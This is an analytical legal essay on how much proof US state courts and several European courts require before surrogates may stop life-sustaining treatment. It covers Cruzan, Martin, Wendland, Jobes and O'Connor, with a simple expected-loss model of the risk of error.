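In a footnote, Rehnquist quoted two definitions of clear and convincing evidence that state courts had used in similar cases. Under the definition from a New York case about a patient named O'Connor, the evidence must persuade the judge or jury that the patient had "a firm and settled commitment to the termination of life supports" in circumstances like those before the court. Under the definition from New Jersey's *Jobes* case, the evidence must produce "a firm belief or conviction as to the truth of the allegations" and be so "clear, direct and weighty and convincing" that the judge or jury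 can reach a clear conviction, "without hesitancy", about the precise facts in issue.

New Jersey's definition concerns how sure the judge is, while New York's also concerns how firmly the patient had made up her mind. Rehnquist nevertheless presented them as two versions of one standard. Suppose a woman had recorded a video saying that, on balance, she would probably rather not have a feeding tube. A judge who watched it could be completely sure of what she thought, which would satisfy the New Jersey definition, but could hardly find a firm and settled commitment. A state that adopts New York's wording therefore asks for more certainty and also changes what a surrogate has to prove.

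In the same footnote, Rehnquist noted that the evidence in both of those cases was "arguably stronger" than the evidence about Cruzan, and that both courts had found it insufficient. That made it hard to say that Missouri had applied the standard unreasonably.

### Rehnquist's reasons and Brennan's replies

Rehnquist argued mainly that nobody can correct the mistake if a court wrongly lets a patient die. If the court wrongly keeps her alive, later events may still correct the mistake or limit the damage. He mentioned advances in medicine, new evidence about what she wanted, changes in the law and her unexpected death.

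Brennan, joined in dissent by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, answered that wrongly continuing treatment is as irrevocable for the patient as wrongly stopping it. A person who would have refused treatment spends years in a state she considered degrading, while her family suffers for longer and their memories of her become more distorted. Stopping treatment later undoes none of this. He called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", and said that the chance of a medical breakthrough was for the patient to weigh, so it should count only in working out what she would have chosen.

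He was right that nobody can give those years back. But Rehnquist's asymmetry still partly holds, because a harm that a court can stop after two years is smaller than one it can never stop. How much smaller depends on how likely the correction is and how long it takes. Medical progress was unlikely to help Cruzan. According to American Medical Association figures that Brennan cited, about 100,000 patients had entered vegetative states from lack of oxygen over twenty years, and doctors had documented even partial recovery in only three. The longest anyone had been in that state before recovering was 22 months, and Cruzan had been in it for seven years.

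Rehnquist also worried about abuse, since some patients have no loving relatives and some relatives do not protect the patient. Brennan thought trial judges could identify and exclude anyone with bad motives. A high standard of proof is a blunt way to deal with dishonest families because it burdens honest ones just as much. It may even favor the dishonest, who can invent a clear statement as easily as a vague one, while an honest witness has to report what the patient actually said.

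A third concern was that there may be nobody to argue the other side. The state opposed the Cruzans because Nancy was in a state hospital. In a private hospital, the only other party may be a guardian ad litem who agrees with the family, as McCanse did. Rehnquist thought a state could allow for this by requiring stronger evidence. Brennan preferred to look for more evidence. A guardian ad litem could use the state's legal powers to question other relatives, friends, clergy and doctors. If everyone still agreed after that, he thought there was probably no real dispute.

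Brennan's remedy is better where it is available, because even a skeptical judge who hears only three witnesses knows only what those three said. But it depends on the guardian searching hard for people who might disagree, and a guardian who already accepts the family's view has little reason to do that.

Rehnquist's last main point concerned the risk of error. The more proof a party needs, the more often that party will lose when it should have won. He thought Missouri could put that risk on those who wanted to end treatment, and he pointed out that the Court had required the same standard before the government could deport someone, commit someone to a mental institution or end a parent's rights. Brennan replied that in those cases the standard protected an individual's liberty against the government, whereas Missouri was using it to obstruct an individual's liberty. The family's lawyers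 had made a related argument in *Petitioners' Reply Brief* (Kelly, Bonner and colleagues, 1989), where they argued that the state should have to produce clear and convincing evidence.

Rehnquist answered that Missouri was also protecting an individual, because Cruzan had an interest in her own life. Whether this protected her depends on whether she would have wanted to be kept alive, which the court was trying to determine.

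Brennan also warned that a strict rule could lead to avoidable deaths. Doctors often start a treatment that has only a small chance of working, on the understanding that they can stop if it fails. If stopping is very difficult, families and doctors may decide not to start. Joe Cruzan's experience gives this some support. In Frontline's *The Death of Nancy Cruzan* (1992), he recalled signing the consent form for the feeding tube and said that, looking back, he would rather have let her go on the night of the crash.

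### The risk of error in numbers

None of the justices put numbers on these losses. The following is only an illustration, but it helps to show what they disagreed about.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse the treatment. Let *W* be the loss from wrongly withdrawing it, when she would have wanted it, and *C* the loss from wrongly continuing it, when she would have refused. If treatment stops, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. If treatment continues, the expected loss is *pC*. Withdrawal is justified when the first of these is smaller than the second:

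(1 − *p*)*W* < *pC*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*)

If the two losses are equal, *p* has to be above 0.5, the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. If wrongly withdrawing treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

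Suppose there are 100 patients, each with an 80 percent chance that they would refuse treatment. Doctors would go against the wishes of about 20 patients if they withdrew treatment from all 100, and about 80 if they continued it.

| How bad is wrongly withdrawing? | *p* must exceed | Loss if treatment stops for all 100 | Loss if it continues for all 100 | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as wrongly continuing | 0.5 | 20*C* | 80*C* | Stopping |
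| Three times as bad | 0.75 | 60*C* | 80*C* | Stopping |
| Nine times as bad | 0.9 | 180*C* | 80*C* | Continuing |

So two judges could believe all the testimony, agree that there was an 80 percent chance Cruzan would have refused, and still reach opposite decisions. This is a large part of the disagreement between Rehnquist and Brennan. Rehnquist thought *W* was much larger than *C*, because death is final and a wrongly prolonged life can still be ended later. He also let Missouri count its own interest in preserving life, which raises *W* further. Brennan argued that *C* was much larger than the majority admitted, and that the state's interest should not count at all until somebody had established what Cruzan wanted. He wrote that accuracy "must be our touchstone", which makes most sense if the two losses are fairly close, though he never said they were equal.

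According to the medical evidence, Cruzan could neither enjoy being alive nor suffer from it, so it is unclear how much she would lose through either mistake. The main thing she could still lose was the chance to have her life end, or go on, as she would have chosen, and she could lose that either way. This favors a ratio nearer to Brennan's. A high threshold is easier to defend for a conscious patient like Claire Conroy, who sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair, because wrongly withdrawing treatment also takes away whatever pleasure the patient has left.

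Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented separately, did not think the case should depend on *p* alone. Teel and the guardian ad litem had both concluded that stopping was in Cruzan's best interests, and nobody disputed it. Stevens thought the Constitution required the state to respect those interests. He pointed out that a rule based only on earlier statements does nothing for children, or for the many adults who never said what they wanted.

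The arithmetic also needs care because *p* may start high. Brennan cited a 1988 Colorado poll in which 85 percent of respondents said they would not want artificial feeding if they became permanently unconscious. If *p* measures only how likely Cruzan was to refuse, that poll is relevant, and *p* might start at 0.85 before anyone testifies. Raising *p* from 0.85 (odds of about 5.7 to 1) to 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) requires testimony that is only about 1.6 times as likely if she would have refused as if she would not. A serious half-hour conversation about vegetative states is surely stronger evidence than that.

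Missouri's judges would not have accepted this reasoning, because they wanted proof of Cruzan's own wishes, and a poll of strangers provides no specific evidence of them. Their view has some merit, because a person with unusual values needs protection from the assumption that she is like everyone else. But it means that Missouri's standard of clear and convincing evidence required both a high probability and evidence about Cruzan herself.

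### Demanding more proof and leaving evidence out

A standard of proof determines how high *p* must be before a court will act. Rules about which evidence a court may consider affect how it estimates *p*. The two are easy to confuse because both can make a surrogate lose, but they need different justifications.

Suppose the probability that Cruzan would have refused treatment is 0.92 given all the testimony, but only 0.85 if a judge ignores what her mother and sister said. If the threshold for withdrawing treatment is 0.9, ignoring them changes the result. A state can defend that threshold by arguing that wrongly withdrawing treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it. But this argument does not justify ignoring the relatives, because however bad a wrongful death is, a court will usually estimate its risk more accurately with more relevant evidence.

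Brennan also objected to Missouri's limits on what counted as evidence, which he considered more serious than the high standard itself. Missouri required no proof to continue the feeding, but he read its decision as allowing only specific statements about treatment, and probably only formal written ones, as evidence for stopping it. He complained that the majority had not considered what Cruzan told her sister, the family's certainty about her wishes, or the guardian ad litem's conclusion that the evidence was clear and convincing.

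Missouri had not formally excluded the testimony. Teel heard it all, and the higher court held that it was too unreliable to count as clear proof. But Robertson came close to ruling out a whole category of evidence by asking for "inherently reliable" evidence, and giving a kind of evidence no weight has the same effect on the family as refusing to hear it.

Rehnquist defended leaving evidence out by comparing it to the law of wills. Most states, he noted, do not allow oral testimony to prove what someone wanted done with their property after death. A will has to be in writing, and this sometimes defeats what the dead person intended, but "the Constitution does not require general rules to work faultlessly," he wrote. He saw no reason why states could not be as strict about life as they are about property.

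The comparison with wills is partly sound, because in both situations the person who could best contradict a false story is unable to speak. But most people know that a will has to be in writing, while few people in 1990 had written down their treatment wishes, and Missouri's own form for doing so did not cover feeding tubes. The defaults also differ in how well they match what people want. If someone dies without a valid will, the property usually goes to close relatives, which is roughly what many people would choose. In Missouri, a vegetative patient without formal proof stayed on a feeding tube, which most people in the Colorado poll said they would not want.

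### Naming a person instead of a treatment

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the five-justice majority but wrote separately about evidence. She noted that few people leave explicit instructions, and that states considering only such instructions will often fail to honor what patients wanted. She suggested that states also consider a patient's appointment of a proxy to make health care decisions, which she called an "equally probative source of evidence". She thought the Constitution may well require states to follow the proxy's decisions, a question the majority left open.

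If a woman signs a form naming her sister as her proxy, the form is good evidence of whom she trusted but shows very little about whether she would have wanted a feeding tube. O'Connor's point works because a court that honors the appointment has to determine only whom the patient chose, which a signed form can establish fairly easily, and not what she thought about feeding tubes. The LSU Law Center notes that such a proxy could end up with more authority than a guardian appointed under a restrictive state law, as the Cruzans were.

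Cruzan had never signed such a form, but Comer testified that Cruzan hoped her family knew her wishes because the decision was usually up to them. This is some evidence that Cruzan expected her family to decide and did not object, although that is much less than choosing them.

### The witnesses who called the family

The Cruzans went back to Judge Teel with new evidence. Their lawyer, William Colby, told Frontline that after the argument in Washington, three people had called the family to say they had known Nancy and talked with her about these issues. Nieland (1994), in *Nancy Cruzan's sister discusses long court battle*, reports that Cruzan had discussed the Karen Quinlan case with the new witnesses. She had also reportedly mentioned a disabled girl who survived only through force-feeding, and said she would not want such a life. Cruzan's physician, James Davis, who had previously wanted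 to continue the feeding, now testified that if he imagined himself in her condition, "it would be a living hell".

On December 14, 1990, Teel found "by clear and convincing evidence" that Cruzan's intent would be "to terminate her nutrition and hydration". The hospital stopped the feeding within hours. Protesters tried to get into the hospital to reconnect the tube, and right-to-life groups failed seven times to get a court order to reconnect it. She died on December 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted* (1990). Missouri had set the standard that the new testimony met, and the Supreme Court had only allowed the state to use it, although the newspaper wrote that the Court had set the criteria.

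Rehnquist was therefore right about new evidence in this case, and Brennan was wrong. Less than six months after the ruling, new evidence of Cruzan's wishes had corrected what Teel now found to be a mistake. Such evidence may not have been hypothetical even when Brennan wrote, since Nieland reports that the witnesses' recollections surfaced during the appeals, when the courts could not admit them.

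But this is weak support for relying on new evidence in general. Nothing about Cruzan had changed since the crash, and the witnesses had known all along what she had told them. But her name was now in the national news, and most patients never get that publicity. A more thorough search before the first trial might have found the same people in 1988, which supports Brennan's idea of an investigating guardian. The correction also came about three and a half years after her parents first asked the hospital to stop, and those years were part of the harm Brennan had described.

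It is also hard to say how much stronger the new testimony was. The remark about the force-fed girl concerned feeding, which the earlier testimony had not addressed. Otherwise the witnesses again reported informal reactions to other people's illnesses, the kind of evidence the Missouri Supreme Court had dismissed two years earlier. Davis's change of mind was relevant to whether Cruzan's life was good for her, but it was almost no evidence of what she would have chosen.

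The witnesses had also come forward after hearing about a famous case, and news coverage can shape what people think they remember. By the second hearing, the state had withdrawn and McCanse supported the family, so no party had any reason to question the new witnesses closely. Rehnquist had given weakly adversarial hearings as one reason for demanding clear and convincing evidence, and the Cruzans finally met that standard at such a hearing.

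## Where is strict proof still required?

*Cruzan* let each state choose how much proof to require. Over the next eleven years, the highest courts of Michigan, Wisconsin and California each ruled on a patient who had severe brain damage but, unlike Nancy Cruzan, was not in a vegetative state. In each case a wife or sister wanted to stop the tube feeding, and the court refused to allow it.

### Michael Martin's promise from his wife

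Michael Martin suffered a severe head injury in a car accident on January 16, 1987. He could no longer walk or talk and depended on a feeding tube. Doctors disagreed about how much he understood. One testified that he had no voluntary control over his limbs, while another said he recognized faces, responded emotionally and answered simple questions by moving his head. They all agreed that he was neither vegetative nor terminally ill.

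In 1992 Martin's wife and guardian, Mary, asked a court for permission to stop his feeding. His mother and sister opposed her. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Martin* (1995) reproduces much of Mary's affidavit, which described a series of conversations that continued until a few weeks before the crash. Many took place after they had watched a film together. After films about people who could no longer feed or dress themselves, he told her, "I would never want to live like that." He was a keen hunter who worried about accidents, and he made her promise not to let him live "if I can't be the person I am right now". He said he would haunt her if she broke the promise.

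Two co-workers also remembered him saying he would not want to live in a vegetative state. Both added that his present condition was not what he had been talking about.

The trial judge found Mary's evidence clear and convincing but at first thought it could not count because Martin had put nothing in writing. After an appeal, the judge ruled that it did count, and the Court of Appeals agreed. On August 22, 1995, the Michigan Supreme Court reversed by six votes to one. The court required clear and convincing proof that Martin had made a "serious, well thought out, consistent decision" to refuse treatment in these circumstances or highly similar ones. A surrogate could not infer that decision from Martin's values.

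The majority did not say that Mary was lying. It weighed her account against the co-workers' testimony, a doctor's impression that Martin was content, and evidence that he had indicated "no" when asked whether he ever felt he did not want to go on living. But the co-workers knew only what he had meant when he talked to them, not what he had meant when he talked to his wife about people who needed help to dress. His "no" is some evidence of how he felt at the time, but the doctors who assessed his capacity agreed that he could not make a medical decision.

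Mary's own affidavit gives a better reason for doubt. Martin had told her that people on machines would always be in pain, but he now indicated that he had none. When he refused such a life, he may have been imagining a worse one than he ended up with.

Justice Levin, the lone dissenter, pointed out that every disinterested body that had already examined the case had been convinced: a hospital ethics committee, the guardian ad litem and both lower courts. The committee's view deserves less weight because it had not consulted Martin's other relatives or anyone at the center where he lived.

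### One remark in thirty years

Edna M.F. was a 71-year-old former journalist with Alzheimer's disease. She was bedridden and had been fed through a tube since 1988. Her sister and guardian, Betty Spahn, wanted to stop the feeding, but could report only one relevant remark, from 1966 or 1967. Their mother was then recovering from depression, and Spahn's mother-in-law was dying of cancer. Edna said, "I would rather die of cancer than lose my mind." Spahn acknowledged that she and Edna had never discussed withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

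The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *In the Matter of the Guardianship and Protective Placement of Edna M.F.* (1997) that if a patient is not vegetative and has left no advance directive, the guardian must prove that the patient clearly stated what they wanted in these circumstances. But the guardian has to prove this only by a preponderance of the evidence.

Wisconsin is therefore strict about what the patient must have said but fairly lenient about how sure the judge must be that she said it. Suppose one witness reports that a woman with dementia once said, "If I lose my mind, never feed me through a tube," and the judge thinks she probably said it but has real doubts. Her guardian could win in Wisconsin but would lose in Michigan. Even if ten reliable witnesses had heard Edna's remark about cancer, Spahn would still have lost in both states, because the remark was not about treatment.

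Wisconsin lets the guardian of a vegetative patient stop treatment without any statement of the patient's wishes, if stopping is in the patient's best interests. One of Edna's doctors testified that she "approximates but does not entirely meet" the definition of a persistent vegetative state, because she showed minimal response to her surroundings. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, noted that Spahn could ask for new diagnoses. If doctors then found Edna vegetative, Spahn could stop the feeding without further evidence of her wishes. This sharp line is easy to apply, but the need for evidence of Edna's wishes could change from one month to the next.

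The majority defended the line partly by saying Edna could probably feel the pain of starving. Abrahamson thought this went beyond the evidence. One doctor believed Edna was not in pain, and another thought she might be able to feel pain but that no physician could tell whether she did.

The case also shows a way to address Chief Justice Rehnquist's worry about one-sided hearings. Spahn and the guardian ad litem both wanted to stop the feeding, so the court appointed a lawyer, Howard Eisenberg, to argue for keeping Edna alive. This deals with the problem more directly than a higher standard of proof, which makes a weak case harder to win but doesn't help the court find what is wrong with it.

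### Three memories of one conversation

Robert Wendland rolled his truck while driving drunk on September 29, 1993. He spent several months in a coma and then slowly improved. At his best he could throw and catch a ball, draw circles and drive an electric wheelchair with help, but he could not speak, and doctors expected no further mental recovery. His wife, Rose, authorized three operations to replace his feeding tube and refused a fourth. A twenty-member hospital ethics committee unanimously supported her without speaking to his mother or sister. His mother and sister then went to court to stop her.

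The California Supreme Court's *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001) describes two conversations from before the crash. In the first, Rose was deciding whether to turn off her dying father's respirator, and Robert said he would never want to live like that. The second came after he had begun to drink heavily. His brother Michael warned him that he might end up in a hospital bed "just like a vegetable". Three people remembered his reply:

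- Rose recalled "Just let me go. Leave me alone."
- Michael recalled "Don't let them do that to me."
- His daughter Katie recalled him saying he would not want to live if he could not provide for his family, enjoy the outdoors, feed himself, talk or communicate.

In April 1997 Wendland's doctor questioned him using a device that said "yes" or "no" when Wendland pressed a button. Wendland indicated that he was in pain, wanted to be left alone and did not want more therapy. When the doctor asked whether he wanted to die, he did not answer.

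The trial judge refused Rose's request, and on August 9, 2001, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld that refusal. The court required clear and convincing evidence either that Wendland would have refused the feeding or that ending it was in his best interests, and it found neither. Wendland had died after the oral argument, but the justices decided the case anyway because patients this ill often die before a court can rule.

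The trial judge summarized the testimony as a wish not to live like a "vegetable", and the justices accepted his assessment. That summary leaves out Katie's version, which fits her father's condition rather well. But the three accounts differ in the details that matter, and Wendland was angry when he spoke and apparently recovering from a night of drinking. A judge could reasonably doubt that he had made a settled decision.

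The justices also thought it "difficult to ignore" the patient's silence when the doctor asked about dying. But the doctor could not tell whether the patient understood the questions. If his silence counts as evidence, his "yes" to being left alone should count too.

### Awareness and the missing agent

The commission that drafted California's statute had said the ordinary preponderance standard would apply. The court departed from this only for conscious patients whose conservator (the state's term for a guardian) wants to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, mainly because such a patient may feel the effects of hunger and thirst. Rose's side replied that a conscious patient may also experience treatment as an intrusion and its withdrawal as a release. The justices accepted this possibility but answered, as Rehnquist had, that only a decision to treat can be reversed.

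By the earlier arithmetic, a patient's awareness justifies stricter proof only if it raises *W*, the loss from wrongly withdrawing treatment, by a larger proportion than *C*, the loss from wrongly continuing it. It probably does for a patient who enjoys part of each day. This is less clear for Wendland, whose medical evaluation described agitation, aggression and a generally unhappy mood.

The court also wanted more proof because Wendland had not appointed an agent. People presumably choose an agent they trust deeply, so a court can assume the agent will follow their wishes. But a judge chooses a conservator, who may be a stranger or a public official. This argument is convincing for officials, but less so for a wife who had visited her husband every day while he was in a coma. Wendland's mother and sister were also close relatives, though, and they disagreed with his wife. If he had named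 an agent, everyone would at least have known whose judgment he preferred.

One group objected that the high standard would frustrate the wishes of young people, who rarely plan for incapacity, and of poor people, who are less able to pay for legal documents. The court replied that Californians can name a surrogate or give specific instructions by telling their supervising physician. This option helps a patient who enters a hospital awake and expects to get worse, but not someone who loses consciousness in a crash.

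The ruling does not cover patients who are permanently unconscious, left formal instructions, or chose an agent. *The Robert Wendland case* (2002), an article about the ruling's consequences for doctors, concludes that the standard of proof is lower in some cases without a conservator. A family that asks a court to appoint one may therefore make its own task harder. According to Santa Clara University's *Medical decision making for publicly conserved*, people still disagree about the ruling's scope, which adds to confusion over patients in the care of public guardians.

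The other two decisions also remain important. The State Bar of Michigan calls *Martin* the state's leading case on conscious, formerly capable adults. It adds that courts may accept less proof if the patient is permanently unconscious, near death or in pain that nobody can relieve. In the notes to its guardianship statute, the Wisconsin Legislature cites *Edna M.F.* as the rule for patients who are not in a vegetative state.

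### New York changes what has to be proved

New York was once among the strictest states, requiring clear and convincing proof that the patient had been firmly committed to refusing life support. A task force proposed a general law on surrogates in 1991 (Swidler, 2023, *The Repeal of NY's DNR Law*), but the Family Health Care Decisions Act did not become law until 2010.

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Health care decisions for adult patients by surrogates* (2020) gives first priority as surrogate to a court-appointed guardian with authority over health care, then to the patient's spouse or domestic partner, adult children, parents, adult siblings and close friends, in that order. The surrogate must follow the patient's wishes, including religious and moral beliefs. If these are not reasonably known and could not be learned with reasonable diligence, the surrogate decides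 according to the patient's best interests. NYACP, a physicians' organization, states that the Act does not require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes.

The Act is stricter about the patient's medical condition. A surrogate may refuse life-sustaining treatment only in one of these situations:

- The treatment would be an extraordinary burden, and the patient is either permanently unconscious or expected to die within six months even with treatment.
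- The patient has an irreversible or incurable condition, and treatment would involve such pain, suffering or other burden that it would reasonably be considered inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome.

In both situations, a second practitioner must independently agree with the medical findings. In a nursing home, an ethics committee or a court must also review decisions based on the second situation, except decisions to withhold resuscitation. In a general hospital, a similar review is required if the attending practitioner objects to a decision to stop tube feeding based on the second situation.

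The second situation resembles Conroy's limited-objective test, but it considers burdens other than pain, as Justice Handler had urged. It also requires no minimum evidence of what the patient wanted, so patients who have outlived their friends are not automatically worse off.

Mary Martin could easily have lost in New York too. She would not have had to show that her husband had foreseen his exact condition, but she would have had to show that the feeding was inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome for him. That is hard to show for a man who seemed content and indicated that he was in no pain.

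These medical conditions apply even if the surrogate knows exactly what the patient wanted. New York still gives more force to a decision the patient expressed herself than to a relative's report of her wishes. Doctors need not seek a surrogate's consent if she refused life-sustaining treatment in writing, or aloud in the hospital before two adult witnesses, one of them a health or social services practitioner affiliated with the hospital.

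### Missouri has moved much less

The Missouri General Assembly's *2023 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2023) still includes notes on both *Cruzan* rulings under the living-will law, which remains limited to patients close to death. People can now also protect themselves by appointing an agent through a durable power of attorney for health care. LSMO, a legal-aid organization, says they can also write directives that go beyond the living-will law and refuse tube feeding, but that these need to be "clear and convincing".

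Missouri legislators have repeatedly proposed a law that would let relatives decide without a court appointment. The official summary of the latest House version, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1886*, lists similar bills from 2024 and 2025. A Senate version died on May 16, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *MO SB356* (2025). A committee approved a new Senate version on April 8, 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 1536* (2026). The large health care bill that the legislature passed that year, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2372* (2026), does not include the proposal.

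The proposal would not bring Missouri close to New York even if it became law. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1886*, the surrogate must always act in the patient's best interests and follows the patient's known beliefs and preferences only if they are consistent with those interests, which reverses the usual order. The surrogate could stop tube feeding only if two doctors certified either that the patient's body could not absorb or tolerate the food, or that death was near in any case and the feeding only prolonged dying and was not needed for comfort. Nancy Cruzan met neither condition, so her parents would still have needed to go to court.

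### Germany, Italy and France

All three countries accept a wide range of evidence about a patient's wishes, including remarks that relatives remember. They differ more in how certain the decision-maker must be.

In Germany, section 1827 of the Civil Code (section 1901a until 2023) applies whatever the patient's illness or its stage. If no written directive fits the situation, the patient's legal representative must work out the patient's treatment wishes or "presumed will". The presumed will must be based on concrete indications, such as the patient's earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values; what most people would want is not enough.

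In September 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice called for strict proof of the wishes of a woman in a vegetative state. She had left no written directive, but her family said she had spoken against life-prolonging treatment. The court held that the proof did not have to be stricter just because she was not about to die, and sent the case back for the evidence to be reexamined. In practice, a judge often never tests such evidence, because court approval is necessary only if the doctor and the representative disagree about what the patient would want.

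Italy's leading case concerned Eluana Englaro, who had been in a vegetative state since a car accident in January 1992. Her father wanted to end her tube feeding. On October 16, 2007, the Court of Cassation held that a judge could authorize this only if the vegetative state was irreversible by rigorous medical standards and clear, unambiguous and convincing evidence showed that the request reflected her own wishes. That evidence could come from her earlier statements and from her personality, way of life and convictions.

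In July 2008 a Milan appeal court found both conditions met. It relied on friends' memories of what she had said, including her remarks after another friend fell into a coma, and on accounts of her independent character. She died in February 2009. The Italian standard is worded almost the same as the American one, but the Milan court counted evidence of character toward meeting it. Claire Conroy's nephew had offered mostly evidence of that kind, and the New Jersey court found it well short of clear proof.

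In France the doctor makes the decision, after consulting colleagues and the family. Vincent Lambert, a nurse, suffered severe brain damage in a road accident in 2008 and left no written directive. His wife reported, with details and dates, that he had said more than once that he would not want to be kept alive in a state of great dependence. One of his brothers confirmed this, and several other siblings thought it was in character. His parents opposed stopping treatment but did not claim he had ever said the opposite.

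On June 24, 2014, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the doctor's decision to stop Lambert's tube feeding. It held that a doctor must give special importance to the patient's wishes and, if nobody knows them, may not presume that the patient would refuse to be kept alive. It did not say how probable a refusal had to be. On June 5, 2015, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to five that stopping treatment would not violate the right to life. It left states considerable room to choose their own procedures and accepted that the French judges could treat the testimony about Lambert's wishes as precise enough. Further litigation delayed the end of treatment, and Lambert died in July 2019.

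The rules in these places compare as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Patient's condition | Evidence that counts | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Conscious, formerly capable | Statements about the same or highly similar circumstances | Clear and convincing |
| Wisconsin | Not vegetative | Advance directive or another clear statement | Preponderance, for a clear statement |
| Wisconsin | Vegetative | Best interests, including any clearly expressed wishes | Guardian's good-faith judgment |
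| California | Conscious, with a conservator but no agent or formal instructions | Earlier statements, or evidence of best interests | Clear and convincing |
| New York | Permanently unconscious, dying, or incurably ill and extraordinarily burdened by treatment | Reasonably known wishes and beliefs, otherwise best interests | No clear-and-convincing requirement for wishes; two practitioners agree on medical findings |
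| Missouri | Vegetative, with no agent | Formal directive or reliable evidence of the patient's own wishes | Clear and convincing |
| Germany | Any illness, at any stage | Earlier statements, convictions and personal values | Strict proof, whether or not death is near |
| Italy (*Englaro*) | Irreversibly vegetative | Statements, personality, way of life and convictions | Clear, unambiguous and convincing |
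| France (*Lambert*) | Irreversible brain damage, with treatment only sustaining life | Directives and wishes reported by family and friends | No fixed probability; no presumption of refusal |

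## When does a spoken remark count as proof?

Few people leave written instructions about their medical care, so the evidence of what they wanted is often something they once said to a relative or friend. In *Conroy*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that surrogates and judges should consider all such remarks. It named five things that affect how much a remark proves:

- *Remoteness*: how long ago the person made it.
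- *Consistency*: whether she said the same thing at other times.
- *Thoughtfulness*: whether she had considered the matter or was just reacting to something.
- *Maturity*: whether she was old enough to grasp what she was saying.
- *Specificity*: how closely she described the condition and treatment she later faced.

The court said that if someone young and "in the peak of health" remarks offhand that she would not want to live in a certain condition, that remark alone is not clear proof twenty years later that she would refuse treatment. A position she had thought through and held for years might be, especially if she had written it down or acted on it in a comparable situation. The court was also wary of stock phrases. Someone who says she wants no "heroic measures" if her condition is "hopeless" has not told her surrogate which measures she means or how bad her condition must be to count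 as hopeless.

The judges also said they had been wrong in *Quinlan* to disregard what Karen Quinlan told her friends, because such remarks are "certainly relevant" to what a patient would have chosen. They did not say that her remarks would have been enough.

Remoteness and consistency help show whether the speaker later changed her mind. Thoughtfulness and maturity help show whether she had a settled view when she spoke, and specificity helps show whether that view covers her present condition. All five matter only if she said what the witness reports.

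### Two patients who had talked about Karen Quinlan

Brother Joseph Fox had belonged to a Catholic religious order for over 66 years and lived at a high school it ran in New York State. In 1976 the religious community there held formal discussions of the Quinlan case because the school's mission included teaching Catholic morals. Fox agreed that doctors may end extraordinary life support when there is no reasonable hope of recovery, and said he would want none of this "extraordinary business" himself. He said much the same in 1979, a couple of months before a hernia operation. His heart stopped during the surgery, and at 83 he was on a respirator in a vegetative state.

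Writing for New York's highest court in *Eichner v. Dillon*, Wachtler (1981) called the proof of Fox's wishes "compelling". He described Fox's remarks as "solemn pronouncements and not casual remarks made at some social gathering". Fox was old enough to understand them and had repeated them recently. They clearly applied to his condition, which was the same as Quinlan's. Very few patients could match this record, because Fox had a religious teaching to apply, had colleagues who discussed it formally, and then suffered exactly what they had discussed.

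Nancy Jobes had talked about Quinlan too, but casually. In March 1980, when she was about 24 and pregnant, a car accident killed her fetus, and her brain lost oxygen during the operation that followed. She never regained consciousness. In 1986 a trial judge heard several accounts of what she had said:

- In 1971 she told Deborah Holdsworth, a lifelong friend, that she would not want to live if she were crippled like the children Holdsworth cared for.
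- In the summer of 1975 she told a cousin that she would not want to live like an accident victim whose heart needed a stimulator.
- Mostly in 1976 and 1977, when Quinlan was in the news, she often told her husband that she would not want doctors to keep her alive in that condition.
- In the autumn of 1979 she told another friend it was a shame Quinlan had not died when doctors removed the respirator, because "that wasn't living, it was existing".
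- In late 1979 she told Holdsworth that she would not want a respirator if she had a disease like that of a paralyzed patient Holdsworth had described.

The trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that Jobes would refuse her feeding tube. The Supreme Court of New Jersey disagreed. It called all her remarks "remote, general, spontaneous, and made in casual circumstances", and thought they closely resembled the weak examples in *Conroy*. Her religion did not establish her wishes either, because her minister testified that the Presbyterian Church neither requires nor forbids such treatment.

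"Casual" seems fair, but "remote" does not fit the last two remarks, which Jobes made less than six months before she was injured. She could not change her mind after the injury, so the years before the trial should not count against her. The remark about Quinlan "existing" was also fairly specific. Like Jobes, Quinlan was unconscious, breathed on her own once off the respirator, and needed tube feeding.

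Jobes's family won anyway, because the court let them decide by substituted judgment, as it had let Quinlan's family do. They could draw on her remarks, her values and everything else they knew or sensed about her character, even what they could not put into words. Two independent doctors who knew neurology had to confirm that she would not recover awareness, but nobody had to prove what she would have chosen. The court still cited her remarks as trustworthy evidence supporting the family's judgment.

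### Seventeen years of similar remarks

Several strokes had left Mary O'Connor, a 77-year-old widow, severely demented, largely paralyzed and unable to swallow. She was awake, could say her name and sometimes answered simple questions. In July 1988 her hospital asked a court for permission to feed her through a nasal tube. Her daughters, Helen and Joan, both practical nurses, objected.

O'Connor knew more about illness than most people. According to *In re Westchester County Medical Center* (Simons, 1988), she had worked for twenty years in the emergency room and pathology laboratory of a New York hospital, and had seen her husband, father, stepmother and two brothers through long illnesses. In 1967, when her husband had cancer, she told Helen that she would rather not go on living once she could no longer look after herself or make her own decisions. Between about 1969 and 1973 she told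 a co-worker, James Lampasso, that she never wanted to be a burden, and that it was "monstrous" to use machinery to keep people alive if they were not going to get better. After her own hospital stay for heart failure in late 1984, she told Helen that she would never want any life support.

Two lower courts found these remarks clear and convincing, but New York's highest court reversed them 5 to 2. Wachtler, by then chief judge, wrote for the majority that many people say such things after watching an agonizing death, and that older people "almost invariably" say they do not want to be a burden. If courts accepted this as clear proof, he reasoned, few nursing-home patients would receive life-sustaining treatment. He did not think repeating the remarks over many years made them more serious.

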